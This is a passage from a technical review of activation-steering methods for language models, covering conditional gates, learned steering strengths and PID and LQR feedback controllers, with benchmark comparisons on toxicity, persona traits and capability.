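Most methods that adjust the steering strength measure whether the text needs steering, for example because it is turning toxic. The second premise requires a different signal, one that predicts how a vector's effect will vary. An operator with a perfect toxicity detector would know when to steer, but would still not know what strength to use.

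### Turning steering on and off

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gate called CAST. It uses a behavior vector v, which changes the output, and a condition vector c, which identifies the prompts that should trigger the change:

h' = h + αv if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ; otherwise h' = h

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h along c, sim is cosine similarity and θ is a threshold. This similarity can't be negative. If c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, so the rule measures how much of an activation lies along c, but not whether that part points in the same direction as c or the opposite one.

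Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse only harmful requests. They derived c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with an everyday instruction. They then used a grid search to choose the threshold, the layer, and whether the gate opens above or below the threshold. According to *Literature Review*, a blog summary of the paper, one steered model refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the original code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so the gate can't react to anything the model writes.

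CAST's gate can fail on prompts unlike those used to set it. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested CAST on two sets of math problems and found 0% accuracy with every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, most math prompts fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them.

### Scaling the push with a probe

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, takes an existing steering method and learns only when to apply it. For an added vector, the rule is

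h' = h + α g(h) v, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + b)))

The number g(h) is a probe's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from unwanted text. A token that the probe rates as 90% likely to be toxic gets 90% of the full push. Each steered layer has its own probe, trained to separate unwanted text from neutral text.

Because the training texts have no word-level toxicity labels, the probe is trained on the average activation of each text, although it later scores single tokens. It is also trained on unsteered activations, whereas in use, steering at earlier layers has already changed the residual stream. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that when steering at one layer works, it lowers g at the next layer and so weakens the steering there. DSAS therefore includes some feedback, but it has no setpoint.

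*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) presents a similar rule for truthfulness, ACT. In outline, it is

h' = h + α s(f(h)) v

where f is a probe for truthfulness and s gets larger as the probe detects less of it. ACT also keeps several vectors for different kinds of falsehood. It improved answers in all 38 categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Because ACT varies both the vector and the strength, this overall result doesn't tell us how much the scaling contributed.

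Two outside tests of DSAS gave different results. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, compared DSAS and CAST with constant steering over a range of strengths, which is a fair baseline. On Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, both methods harmed prediction of Wikipedia text less than constant steering did at the same toxicity rate. But Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found little difference between DSAS and constant steering across 11 other tasks. DSAS averaged 75.4% against 73.8% for constant steering on Llama 3.1 8B, and 49.0% against 51.3% on Llama 3.2 1B.

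The choice of prompts probably explains this. Fereidouni and colleagues measured the benefit on prompts that tend to produce toxic text and the damage on Wikipedia sentences, so a gate could do well just by distinguishing the two. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, every prompt called for steering, so there was no useful distinction for the gate to make. DSAS can evidently avoid damaging ordinary text, but neither test shows that its probe predicts how much steering a given toxic prompt needs.

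### Gating each number in the activation

Fereidouni and colleagues also propose a finer gate, GAPS, which works on top of CAST or DSAS:

h' = h + α g(h) (m ⊙ v)

Here m is a list of ones and zeros, one for each number in the activation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of m is 1 only if the corresponding number differs reliably between wanted and unwanted examples and its current value is more typical of the unwanted ones. The second condition assumes that the values in each group follow a bell curve.

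If both bell curves are equally wide, a number meets the second condition when it is closer to its toxic average than to its clean one. Suppose a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in clean text. GAPS pushes it down whenever it is above 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Different numbers meet the condition at different tokens, so the combined push changes in direction as well as size.

Unsteered Gemma 3 produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time. At a fixed capability budget, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS helped less when the aim was to keep a topic such as football out of the text. CAST alone lowered the topic score to 65% of its unsteered level on Gemma 3 and 67% on Qwen3, while CAST with GAPS lowered it to 49% and 61%.

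### Measuring a trial push

Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim proposed in 2024, comes closest to measuring the vector's effect. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, the method runs the model with and without steering at every token and sets the strength from the difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

αₜ = min(KL(steered, unsteered), cap)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If steering would no longer change the next word, for instance because the text is already in the desired language, the strength falls to nearly zero.

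KL divergence measures the size of the effect but not its direction. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be polite or rude. A push that raises the probability of the polite word to 90% and one that lowers it to 10% have the same KL divergence, so the rule gives both the same strength. In Shafran and Geva's terms, the rule measures something like capacity and ignores alignment, so it would steer strongly even during a reversal, when the push has the opposite of its intended effect.

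The two runs also roughly double the computation. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) note that the original evaluation covered one model and four languages. DAS works on the same principle. When Zhu and Zhu compared DAS and ACT with short prefixes, neither method consistently beat the prefixes.

### Learning the strength from examples

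Hsu and colleagues' own method, Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), makes the strength a linear function of the activation:

h' = h + (c·h + b)v

The steering vector v has length 1 and stays fixed. The sensing vector c and the number b differ between layers. If c is zero, the rule reduces to fixed steering with strength b.

For most tasks, Hsu and colleagues built v from 200 labeled prompts and then trained c and b on only ten examples. Each example paired a prompt that didn't mention the task with a completion that carried it out, such as a programming problem with a solution in C++. Training started c and b at zero and adjusted them to make the completions more probable, while v and the model stayed frozen. As a result, c may learn any function of the activation that makes the completions more likely, even one that doesn't measure the trait.

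The baseline used the same vectors with one constant strength for all layers. The researchers used a grid search to find the strength that gave the best outputs on the ten training prompts. They also compared CLAS with LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods that train small additions to a model's weights or activations. The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks, with 50 test prompts each. It leaves out an eleventh task, suppressing refusals.

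| Model | Constant strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |

CLAS was also quicker to tune, taking about 3 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B compared with 65 for the grid search. A written instruction averaged 86.8% on Qwen2.5, about the same as CLAS, but did worse than CLAS on the three Llama models.

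Averaged across models, CLAS beat a constant steering strength by 35 percentage points on avoiding repetition, 34 on step-by-step math, 22 on translation and 21 on multiple-choice questions. It gained only 1.5 points on positive sentiment and lost 5 on elaborate vocabulary. A constant strength worked about as well for the traits that people most often steer.

Even the large gains may not come from choosing a better dose of v. We can rewrite the rule as

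h' = (I + vcᵀ)h + bv

where I is the identity matrix. This is a small, permanent edit to the network, and on Llama 3.1 8B it has 131,104 trainable numbers, while the constant has one. Hsu and colleagues found that CLAS often worked even when v was a random direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 63.1% over all 11 tasks with a random direction, compared with 24.7% for a constant along the same direction. Random directions were competitive with proper steering vectors on six tasks, which included the four with the large gains above. On those tasks, CLAS seems to work more like fine-tuning than like an adjustable dose of a known trait.

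Training alone doesn't explain the gains either. Hsu and colleagues trained a separate constant for each layer on the same examples with the same objective, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.0%, compared with 83.6% for CLAS, so the dependence on the activation matters. However, this objective is a poor way to choose constants, since a single constant scored 46.3% when trained with it and 73.8% when tuned on the model's outputs. A separate constant for each layer, tuned on outputs, would be a stronger baseline, but Hsu and colleagues didn't test this.

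When steering towards step-by-step math, CLAS preserved average accuracy on the 11 tasks better than the constant strength did on all four models. When steering towards refusing toxic requests, both methods succeeded about 95% of the time, but CLAS reduced average accuracy more on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 70B, it fell by 30 points under CLAS and by 8 under the constant strength.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether CLAS could change the strength within one answer. The model had to write a negative version of a document, then a positive version, and then an exact copy, each in its own labeled field. CLAS learned to do this from ten training examples, using one vector per layer and changing its sign between fields, and its copies were nearly perfect. A constant strength can't do this because its sign never changes. A program that reversed the sign at the start of each new field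 would have been a harder baseline to beat, and it wouldn't need to read any activations because the field labels are visible in the text.

### When a learned schedule becomes feedback

Depending on what c learns, CLAS can be either a schedule or a feedback controller. Suppose that training produces c = −Kv and b = Kβ*. The strength is then

c·h + b = K(β* − v·h)

The product v·h is the trait's score, β* is the setpoint and K is the gain, so this is proportional feedback. Because v has length 1, a push of this strength leaves a gap of

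β* − v·h' = (1 − K)(β* − v·h)

A gain of 0.5 halves the gap, a gain of 1 closes it, and a gain above 2 makes it larger than before, with the opposite sign.

In the two-number politeness example, v scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8) and the setpoint is 6.4. With K = 0.5, c is (−0.3, −0.4) and b is 3.2. The sentence at (2, 1) has a score of 2.0 and gets a steering strength of −0.6 − 0.4 + 3.2 = 2.2. Steering raises its score to 4.2, halfway from 2.0 to the setpoint.

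Training will rarely produce a c that lies exactly along v. In general, we can write c = −Kv + u, where u is at right angles to v. If K isn't zero, the strength becomes

c·h + b = K[(b + u·h)/K − v·h]

This is still proportional feedback, but the setpoint, (b + u·h)/K, now moves with the rest of the activation. An operator can find K at each layer from K = −c·v:

- If K is positive, the push weakens as the trait gets stronger, as in ordinary feedback.
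- If K is zero, the push doesn't change the reading that sets it, so the rule is pure scheduling.
- If K is negative, the push strengthens as the trait does, which could make the trait run away over successive layers or tokens.

Training on example completions doesn't rule out any of these cases, and different layers may end up with different ones.

### Several languages and behaviors at once

Gurgurov and colleagues extended CLAS in October 2026 to nine models, nine languages and 14 behaviors, such as being formal, humorous or truthful. They added a penalty that keeps the learned strength near a constant α* that worked well for that model:

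loss = prediction error + λ × average of (strength − α*)²

Without the penalty, the average score on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 78.6 to 75.3, almost the same as with constant steering (75.2). The learned rule therefore depended partly on someone first finding a good constant.

The table gives average scores across the nine models for some of the traits. For most of these traits, the score combines how strongly the answer expresses the trait with how relevant the answer is.

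| Trait | Written instruction | Constant strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 76.9 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Non-toxic | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| In Japanese | 94.8 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| In English | 88.7 | 92.1 | 85.7 |

Averaged over all the languages and behaviors except refusal suppression, CLAS scored 83.8, constant steering 74.7 and a written instruction 83.6. On two Llama models, general-knowledge accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 68.1% with CLAS and 62.3% with constant steering.

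The researchers then steered towards a language and a behavior together. Constant steering scored 49.6, separately trained CLAS rules 64.8, and CLAS rules trained together 82.5. The lower score for separately trained rules is a reason for caution about the third premise, since each rule had to read activations that the other had changed. The comparison with constant steering isn't quite fair, because Gurgurov and colleagues tuned each constant separately and then added the two pushes, whereas the best CLAS rules could adapt to each other during training.

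### Imitating what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took their token-by-token strengths from prompting. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, which a constant push can't reproduce. They therefore trained this rule to imitate the differences:

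h' = h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

Both the vector z and the sensing vector w are learned. The strength can fall to zero, which leaves the token unsteered, but it never changes sign, so the rule can't correct for a reversal.

Their test on persona traits is the best-controlled comparison with constant-strength steering. They trained the constant method's vector in the same way and adjusted each method's overall strength until the answers were equally coherent. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up), on a scale from 0 to 100, at a coherence of 80.

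| Layers steered | Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Constant, difference in means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| One | Constant, trained vector | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| One | Strength varies by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| All | Constant, trained vector | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| All | Strength varies by token | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Varying the strength clearly helped when the researchers steered one layer, but hardly helped when they steered every layer. Scores near 100 leave little room for improvement, so they also compared the methods at the same coherence as prompted text, which is a stricter test for all three models. In that test, with every layer steered, varying the strength scored 3 points lower than fixed strength on Llama 3.2, 5 points higher on Llama 3.1 and the same on Qwen2.5. On the two Llama models, training a better vector helped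 more than varying the strength did.

Heyman and Vandeputte suggest a reason why constant steering strengths work so well. The later layers partly redistribute the effect of a constant push among the tokens, which brings the activations closer to those that a prompt would produce. The model may therefore already make some of the adjustments that a controller would make.

Varying the strength gave a clearer advantage on AxBench, which covers 500 concepts per model and scores answers from 0 to 2. When every layer was steered, varying the strength raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 on Gemma 2 2B and from 1.05 to 1.12 on Gemma 2 9B.

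### Changing the direction as well

When a vector points the wrong way for a context, changing its strength can at best limit the harm. SADI, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, builds a new vector from each input's own activations. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, instead train small additions to the matrices that attention uses to compute its queries, keys, values and output:

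W' = W + λABᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices, so each addition has few parameters. They stay fixed after training, but their effect depends on which tokens attend to which. The result is roughly

h' ≈ h + α(x) d(x)

where both the strength α and the direction d depend on the context x. This stretches the definition of activation steering, since the additions work like a light fine-tune.

For MetaSteer, Jafari and colleagues trained one set of additions per model on pairs of better and worse answers for many concepts, then tested it on new concepts without retraining. On AxBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.55 with MetaSteer and 1.32 with prompting. On a personality benchmark, MetaSteer and the best reference method scored almost the same, at 4.93 and 4.95. The main comparisons don't include steering at a tuned constant strength, so they can't show what the changing direction contributed.

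The researchers also compared MetaSteer's average push for each of 150 concepts with the difference-in-means vector for the same concept. The two agreed most for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and least for changes such as how an argument develops. An ordinary steering vector may be inadequate for the concepts with poor agreement. Because the comparison averages over contexts, it can't show whether these concepts need a push that varies with context, and a better fixed vector might work just as well.

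### What the tests say about the second premise

| Method | What the test varied | Constant-strength baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CAST, DSAS and GAPS | Toxic or topical prompts, and ordinary text | A range of strengths |
| ACT and DAS, in Zhu and Zhu's test | Task and prompt | Best of four strengths, a factor of ten apart |
| CLAS | Prompt, and field within an answer | One strength for all layers, tuned on ten prompts |
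| CLAS extension | Prompt, language and behavior | One strength for all layers, tuned for each trait |
| Imitating a prompt | Prompt and token, for persona traits | Trained vector, matched for coherence |
| MetaSteer | Prompt and concept | None in the main comparisons |

None of these tests compared short conversations with long ones. MetaSteer's evaluation included branching social scenarios in which a model makes several decisions in a row, but the scores don't separate early decisions from late ones.

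Within a single exchange, activations show whether a text needs steering. This is the best-supported version of the second premise, because the gates outperformed constant steering over a range of strengths. The evidence that activations also show how strongly to steer each token is weaker, because the benefit nearly disappeared for persona traits when a good constant strength acted on every layer. No test checked whether activations can predict when a vector will have the opposite of its intended effect, which is when constant steering does the most harm.

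### Blending vectors from different conversation depths

To apply classical gain scheduling to a conversation, an operator could build one vector from first-turn contexts and another from contexts 20 turns long, and blend them at turn n:

v(n) = (1 − w)v₁ + w v₂₀, with w = (n − 1)/19

None of the methods above does this. CLAS and the rule that imitates prompting each learn one formula from single exchanges and apply it in all contexts.

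Blending could also shorten the steering vector. The average of two unit vectors at right angles has length 0.71, and the average of two nearly opposite ones has length close to zero. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors built from contexts full of persona examples steered less effectively than the original vector. Turn number has the same weakness as token count, since two conversations of the same length can change a vector's effect in different ways.

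A simpler option is to train one rule on conversations of different lengths, which largely stopped DIAL's effect from fading. CLAS needs only ten training examples, so this would be easy to test by giving some of them a long conversation history.

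## Feedback control across the layers of one forward pass

Each layer of a language model produces a new activation, so a feedback controller can measure and correct a feature dozens of times before the model produces the next token. PID Steering and Activation-LQR both treat the layers as successive steps for control, but only Activation-LQR takes measurements while the model is answering.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

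A proportional controller applies a correction proportional to the current error, which usually leaves some error. Suppose a heater supplies 1 kW for every degree a room is too cold, and the room loses 1.5 kW through its walls. The heater supplies 1.5 kW only when the room is 1.5 °C too cold, so the temperature settles there. A higher gain reduces the remaining error but makes the temperature more likely to swing back and forth.

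An integral term adds up the past errors and applies a correction proportional to the total. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops growing when the error reaches zero, so the heater can keep supplying 1.5 kW with no error. But if the total is too large when the room reaches the setpoint, the room will overshoot, because the total can shrink only while the room is too warm.

A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and it eases off when the error is closing quickly. A PID controller adds the three terms together:

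u = Kp × error + Ki × sum of past errors + Kd × latest change in error

### PID Steering

In October 2025, Nguyen and colleagues applied this formula with the layer number in place of time. Their error at layer k is a difference in means:

r(k) = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The steering vector for that layer is then

u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd [r(k) − r(k−1)]

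If Ki and Kd are zero, the steering vector is the usual difference-in-means vector multiplied by a constant, which is why Nguyen and colleagues describe existing steering methods as proportional controllers. Adding vectors from different layers makes sense only if they point in roughly the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, without steering, the errors at any two layers have a positive cosine similarity.

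The operator can measure r(k) on unsteered examples or build the vectors in sequence. In the sequential version, the operator steers the examples that lack the trait at one layer, runs them through to the next layer, and measures how much of the difference is left. The earlier method Mean-AcT already built its vectors in sequence, and PID-AcT adds the integral and derivative terms to it.

To analyze the controller, Nguyen and colleagues consider pairs of prompts with and without the trait, and steer only the ones without it. The average difference between them, e, changes from layer to layer according to

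e(k+1) = A(k) e(k) − A(k) u(k) + w(k)

Here A(k) is the layer's Jacobian, averaged over the prompts. The equation is approximate because it treats each layer as linear near the desired activations. The layer transforms the existing error and the push in the same way. The disturbance w(k) covers whatever the averages leave out.

The disturbance w comes mainly from differences between prompts. Suppose two prompts have errors of 1.5 and 2.5, and the layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.3. The average error is 2 and the average multiplier is 0.9, so the predicted average error at the next layer is 1.8. The true average is (0.75 + 3.25) / 2 = 2.0, so w is 0.2.

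### A scalar example

With one number per layer, a multiplier of 0.9 and a constant disturbance of 0.2, the equation becomes

e(k+1) = 0.9 e(k) − 0.9 u(k) + 0.2

Proportional control with u = 0.5e gives e(k+1) = 0.45 e(k) + 0.2, so the error settles at 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36. Raising the gain to 1 reduces the settled error to 0.2. A gain of 2 reduces it to about 0.1, but the error oscillates around that value before settling. Above a gain of about 2.1, the oscillations grow.

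The table starts from an error of 1 and adds integral terms of different sizes to the proportional gain of 0.5.

| Layer | Ki = 0 | Ki = 0.084 | Ki = 0.2 | Ki = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.13 | −0.80 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.39 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

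All three integral gains would eventually remove the error, but with a gain of 0.5 the error at layer 18 is still as large as it would be with no integral term. Swings in the error have time to die down in an aircraft, but a language model has only a few dozen layers, and the activation at the last one determines the next token.

A derivative term doesn't always reduce overshoot. Adding one with Kd = 0.3 to the column with Ki = 0.2 raises the largest overshoot from 0.24 to 0.25, because the error falls more slowly and the integral total builds up for longer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the derivative term reduces the first overshoot, but their proof assumes that the controllers with and without it have the same error and integral total just before the peak. By that layer, the derivative term has already changed both. It did clearly reduce overshoot in their experiments on a randomly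 initialized 150-layer model and on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Stability and the errors that remain

Let M be the largest factor by which any layer's average Jacobian can stretch a vector, and let q be the largest factor left after proportional control, which is at most M × |1 − Kp|. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded with an integral term if

q + M × Ki < 1

In the scalar example, q is 0.45 and M is 0.9, so Ki must be below about 0.61. The paper's formula for the fastest convergence, (1 − q)² / 4M, gives the 0.084 in the table.

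The range of allowed gains is narrower for real models. For Gemma-2-2B with Kp = 1, where q is zero, Nguyen and colleagues give an upper limit on Ki of 0.1355, which implies that M is about 7.4. The same value of M would restrict Kp to between 0.86 and 1.14. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some settings outside it worked. In their toxicity tests, Nguyen and colleagues also tried Kp = 0, and larger integral gains still reduced toxicity.

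The integral term can't remove every kind of error:

- **Disturbances that no push can reach.** A push at one layer affects the next only through A(k). Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 0.9 and the second by 0, and the disturbance is (0.2, 0.1). A steady push of 0.22 on the first number cancels the 0.2, but no push changes the 0.1.
- **Disturbances that change from layer to layer.** The running total reflects past errors, so it lags behind a disturbance that keeps changing. Layers differ from one another, so this is probably common.
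- **Differences between prompts.** The guarantee covers only the average error. If we push both prompts in the earlier example by 2, their errors become −0.5 and 0.5. The average is zero, but neither prompt is on target.

The last limitation matters most for the argument about state-dependent steering, because the reason for measuring the context state is that prompts differ.

*Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the layer-by-layer experiment on a music-generating transformer with only 12 sublayers. Integral action removed the leftover error within those 12 steps, but it needed a higher gain because there were fewer steps. The best integral gain for pitch was eight times the best one for note length, so one setting may not suit every feature. PID control also damaged the music 17–47% less than proportional control alone.

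### Whether PID Steering is closed-loop

Skifstad and colleagues object that the design Nguyen and colleagues call closed-loop is effectively open-loop, and they are right about the version that adds vectors. The operator computes every u(k) from a training set and adds the same vectors to every prompt. Even the sequential version gets its feedback from the training examples. This is like recording a thermostat's heater settings in a test house and replaying them in other houses, whatever their temperature.

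Directional ablation, which Nguyen and colleagues also count as proportional control, does depend on where the activation starts. For a steering vector r of length 1, it removes the part of the activation x that lies along r:

x' = x − (r · x) r

In the two-number politeness example, the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The sentence at (2, 1) has a score of 2.0, so ablation subtracts 2.0 units. The sentence at (5, 5) has a score of 7.0, so ablation subtracts 7.0 units. Both end up with a score of zero. Ablation is therefore feedback with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of zero, although the direction never changes. An operator who wants more of a trait can't use ablation, because the setpoint is always zero.

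PID-AcT adds its vectors, so it is fixed steering by the definitions used so far. The control theory is still useful for designing better fixed vectors, but if PID-AcT beats Mean-AcT, that isn't evidence about whether measuring the context state helps.

Other controllers measure the feature during the run. For example, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers height in a robot model by setting the target at twice the starting height and recomputing the error at every time step. Skifstad and colleagues take their measurements inside the network. They compare two controllers that use the same measurement, the simple Setpoint-PID and the more elaborate Activation-LQR.

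### Building the Activation-LQR controller

Activation-LQR, published in April 2026, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from the 1960s for controlling a linear system while keeping the control effort small. Activation-LQR steers only the newest token, but at every layer. The derivation has five steps.

To measure the feature, Skifstad and colleagues compute a difference-in-means vector at each layer. They call its length μ and rescale it to a unit vector v. The feature strength of an activation z is v · z.

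**Choose a setpoint.** The target at each layer is

β* = λμ

where the operator chooses a single λ for the whole network. Multiplying by μ adjusts for the fact that activations are larger in some layers than in others. The gap is β* − v · z, and the smallest change that would close it is a push of exactly that size along v. Setpoint-PID applies a PID formula to this gap.

The setpoint is measured from zero rather than from either group's average, so λ doesn't have a fixed meaning. In the politeness example μ is 5, so λ = 1 gives a setpoint of 5.0, which is below the polite average of 6.4. This may partly explain why the same λ has different effects on different concepts. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at once with λ = 1, 61% were about football and 18% about church.

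**Approximate the layers.** The controller needs to predict what later layers will do to a push. Skifstad and colleagues take the average activation of the examples with the trait as a reference path through the network, and compute each layer's Jacobian A at that path. If δ is the deviation from the target, then

δ at the next layer ≈ A δ + u

Unlike PID Steering, this controller adds the push u after the layer, so A doesn't transform it until the next layer. The controller sets δ to −(β* − v · z) v, which includes only the gap in the chosen feature and no other differences from the reference path.

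**Weigh errors against pushes.** The controller minimizes a total cost over the layers:

cost = sum of (δᵀQδ + uᵀRu) + a final penalty on δ

The matrix Q sets the price of missing the target, and R sets the price of pushing. A larger R makes the controller gentler.

**Work backwards from the last layer.** The last push has to deal only with the final penalty. Once its cost is known, the controller can work out the best push one layer earlier, and so on back to the start. If S is the cost of a deviation at the next layer, including its effects on all later ones, the best gain is

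K = (S + R)⁻¹ S A

and the push is

u = (β* − v · z) K v

The sentence at (2, 1) again has a setpoint of 6.4 and a gap of 4.4. In this example, this is the last push, S and R are both the identity matrix, and the layer halves the second number while leaving the first alone. The missing politeness is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), which the layer turns into (2.64, 1.76). K is half of A, so the push is (1.32, 0.88), half of the shortfall that will exist after the layer. With R three times as large, the push would make up only a quarter of that shortfall. A controller that pushed along (0.6, 0.8) itself would put too much of the push into the second number.

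Since v and K don't change during a run, K v is a fixed vector at each layer, and only its strength depends on the activation. Activation-LQR therefore has the same form as CLAS, the method that learns a strength from ten examples, except that it measures the activation along −v and steers along K v, whereas CLAS learns what to measure. Activation-LQR can correct a strength that is wrong for the prompt, but not a wrong direction.

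This also suggests saving memory by storing one vector per layer, which would produce the same push as the full gain matrices. Skifstad and colleagues store the matrices, which take up 2.0 GB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that itself uses 9.6 GB.

### Can one set of gains serve every prompt?

Jacobians vary with the context, so in principle each prompt needs its own gains, but computing Jacobians for every new token would be very slow. Skifstad and colleagues argue that a layer's Jacobian is similar across prompts, so they compute the gains once.

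To test this, they sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the few directions each one amplifies most. Their similarity score is 1 if two Jacobians amplify the same directions in the same proportions. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For prompts that were all about clouds, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. They found similar patterns in Llama and Qwen models.

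They also derived an upper bound on the tracking error, which adds up the approximation errors at each layer and shrinks if the controller damps deviations faster than new errors arise. The measured error stayed below the bound in 10 test runs, but they had estimated a constant in the bound from similar runs, which makes this weaker evidence. In a harder test, which used Japanese prompts with a reference path from prompts about code, the bound became much looser, but the actual error remained stable.

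These similarities may be compatible with Shafran and Geva's finding that the best directions for promoting a concept in different contexts are nearly at right angles in early layers. Skifstad and colleagues compare one layer at a time, while Shafran and Geva look at the combined effect of all the remaining layers on the output, and small differences at each layer can compound. If each of 20 layers preserved 90% of the agreement between two contexts, only 12% would be left at the end. The similarity score also gives most weight to the strongest directions, and the direction of a particular trait may not be one of them.

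The two findings are therefore compatible. Similar Jacobians make it plausible that one set of gains can hold v · z near its setpoint in many contexts, but they don't show that the same value of v · z produces the same behavior in each context. Feedback across layers can correct for differences in the starting point, but it can't detect when later computation changes the feature's effect on the words.

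A controller also needs the model to represent the feature as a direction. In July 2026, some of the same researchers applied a smaller version of the regulator to models that control robots by predicting video and actions together (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*). They first checked how well a flat boundary could separate activations for normal and disturbed camera images, using only three dimensions. The separation was clear in two models, where steering worked well, and weak in the third, where it worked badly. Researchers can run this check with little effort before building a controller.

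### Toxicity results

Both papers on language models used 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, repeated the test several times, and counted the toxic continuations with a classifier. The table shows some of Skifstad and colleagues' results. Perplexity measures how unlikely the steered text is according to another model, Mistral 7B, so a large increase suggests less natural writing. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge.

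| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen-2.5-14B: toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% | 3.26% | 8.30 | 79.4% |
| Vector addition | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% | 0.16% | 10.81 | 61.2% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 8.70 | 54.6% | 3.64% | 10.03 | 78.5% |
| PID-AcT | 0.86% | 8.20 | 54.0% | 3.52% | 8.99 | 78.5% |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 53.2% | 0.60% | 8.17 | 78.6% |
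| Activation-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% | 0.12% | 9.01 | 78.5% |

Activation-LQR produced the least toxic text on both models. On Gemma it cut toxicity by 96% but raised perplexity by 37%. Mean-AcT, which measures nothing during the run, cut toxicity by 88% without raising perplexity, and many operators would prefer that result. The case for feedback is stronger on Qwen, where Mean-AcT and PID-AcT didn't reduce toxicity and plain vector addition lowered the MMLU score by 18 points.

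Activation-LQR also lowered Llama-3-8B's toxicity from 7.18% to 0.24% on a separate set of online comments, using vectors built from the original dataset.

PID-AcT and Mean-AcT rank differently in two papers that tested them on Gemma-2-2B. In Nguyen and colleagues' paper, which introduced PID-AcT, 0.51% of continuations were toxic with PID-AcT and 0.68% with sequential Mean-AcT. In Skifstad and colleagues' later paper, the rates were 0.86% with PID-AcT and 0.50% with Mean-AcT. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so neither result shows that one method is better on this model. On Llama-3-8B, PID-AcT had a larger lead in the first paper, at 0.72% against 1.21%, but the two methods were nearly equal in the second, at 0.70% and 0.72%.

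On Gemma, Nguyen and colleagues lowered Mean-AcT's toxicity from 1.12% to 0.68% just by building the vectors in sequence. This was a bigger drop than they then got from adding the integral and derivative terms.

### Does the planning help?

Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR use the same measurement and setpoint, so comparing them shows the effect of Activation-LQR's model of the layers. Skifstad and colleagues tested both at several values of λ on highly toxic prompts, which unsteered models continued with toxic text 31–44% of the time. At the same λ, Setpoint-PID usually reduced toxicity more, but its text became incoherent at lower values of λ than Activation-LQR's did.

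The same λ has different effects under the two controllers, so the table compares them at similar levels of toxicity, which is fairer. It reports the share of word pairs that are distinct, which falls when a model repeats itself.

| Model | Setpoint-PID: toxic | Distinct pairs | Activation-LQR: toxic | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0% | 40% | 0.8% | 48% |
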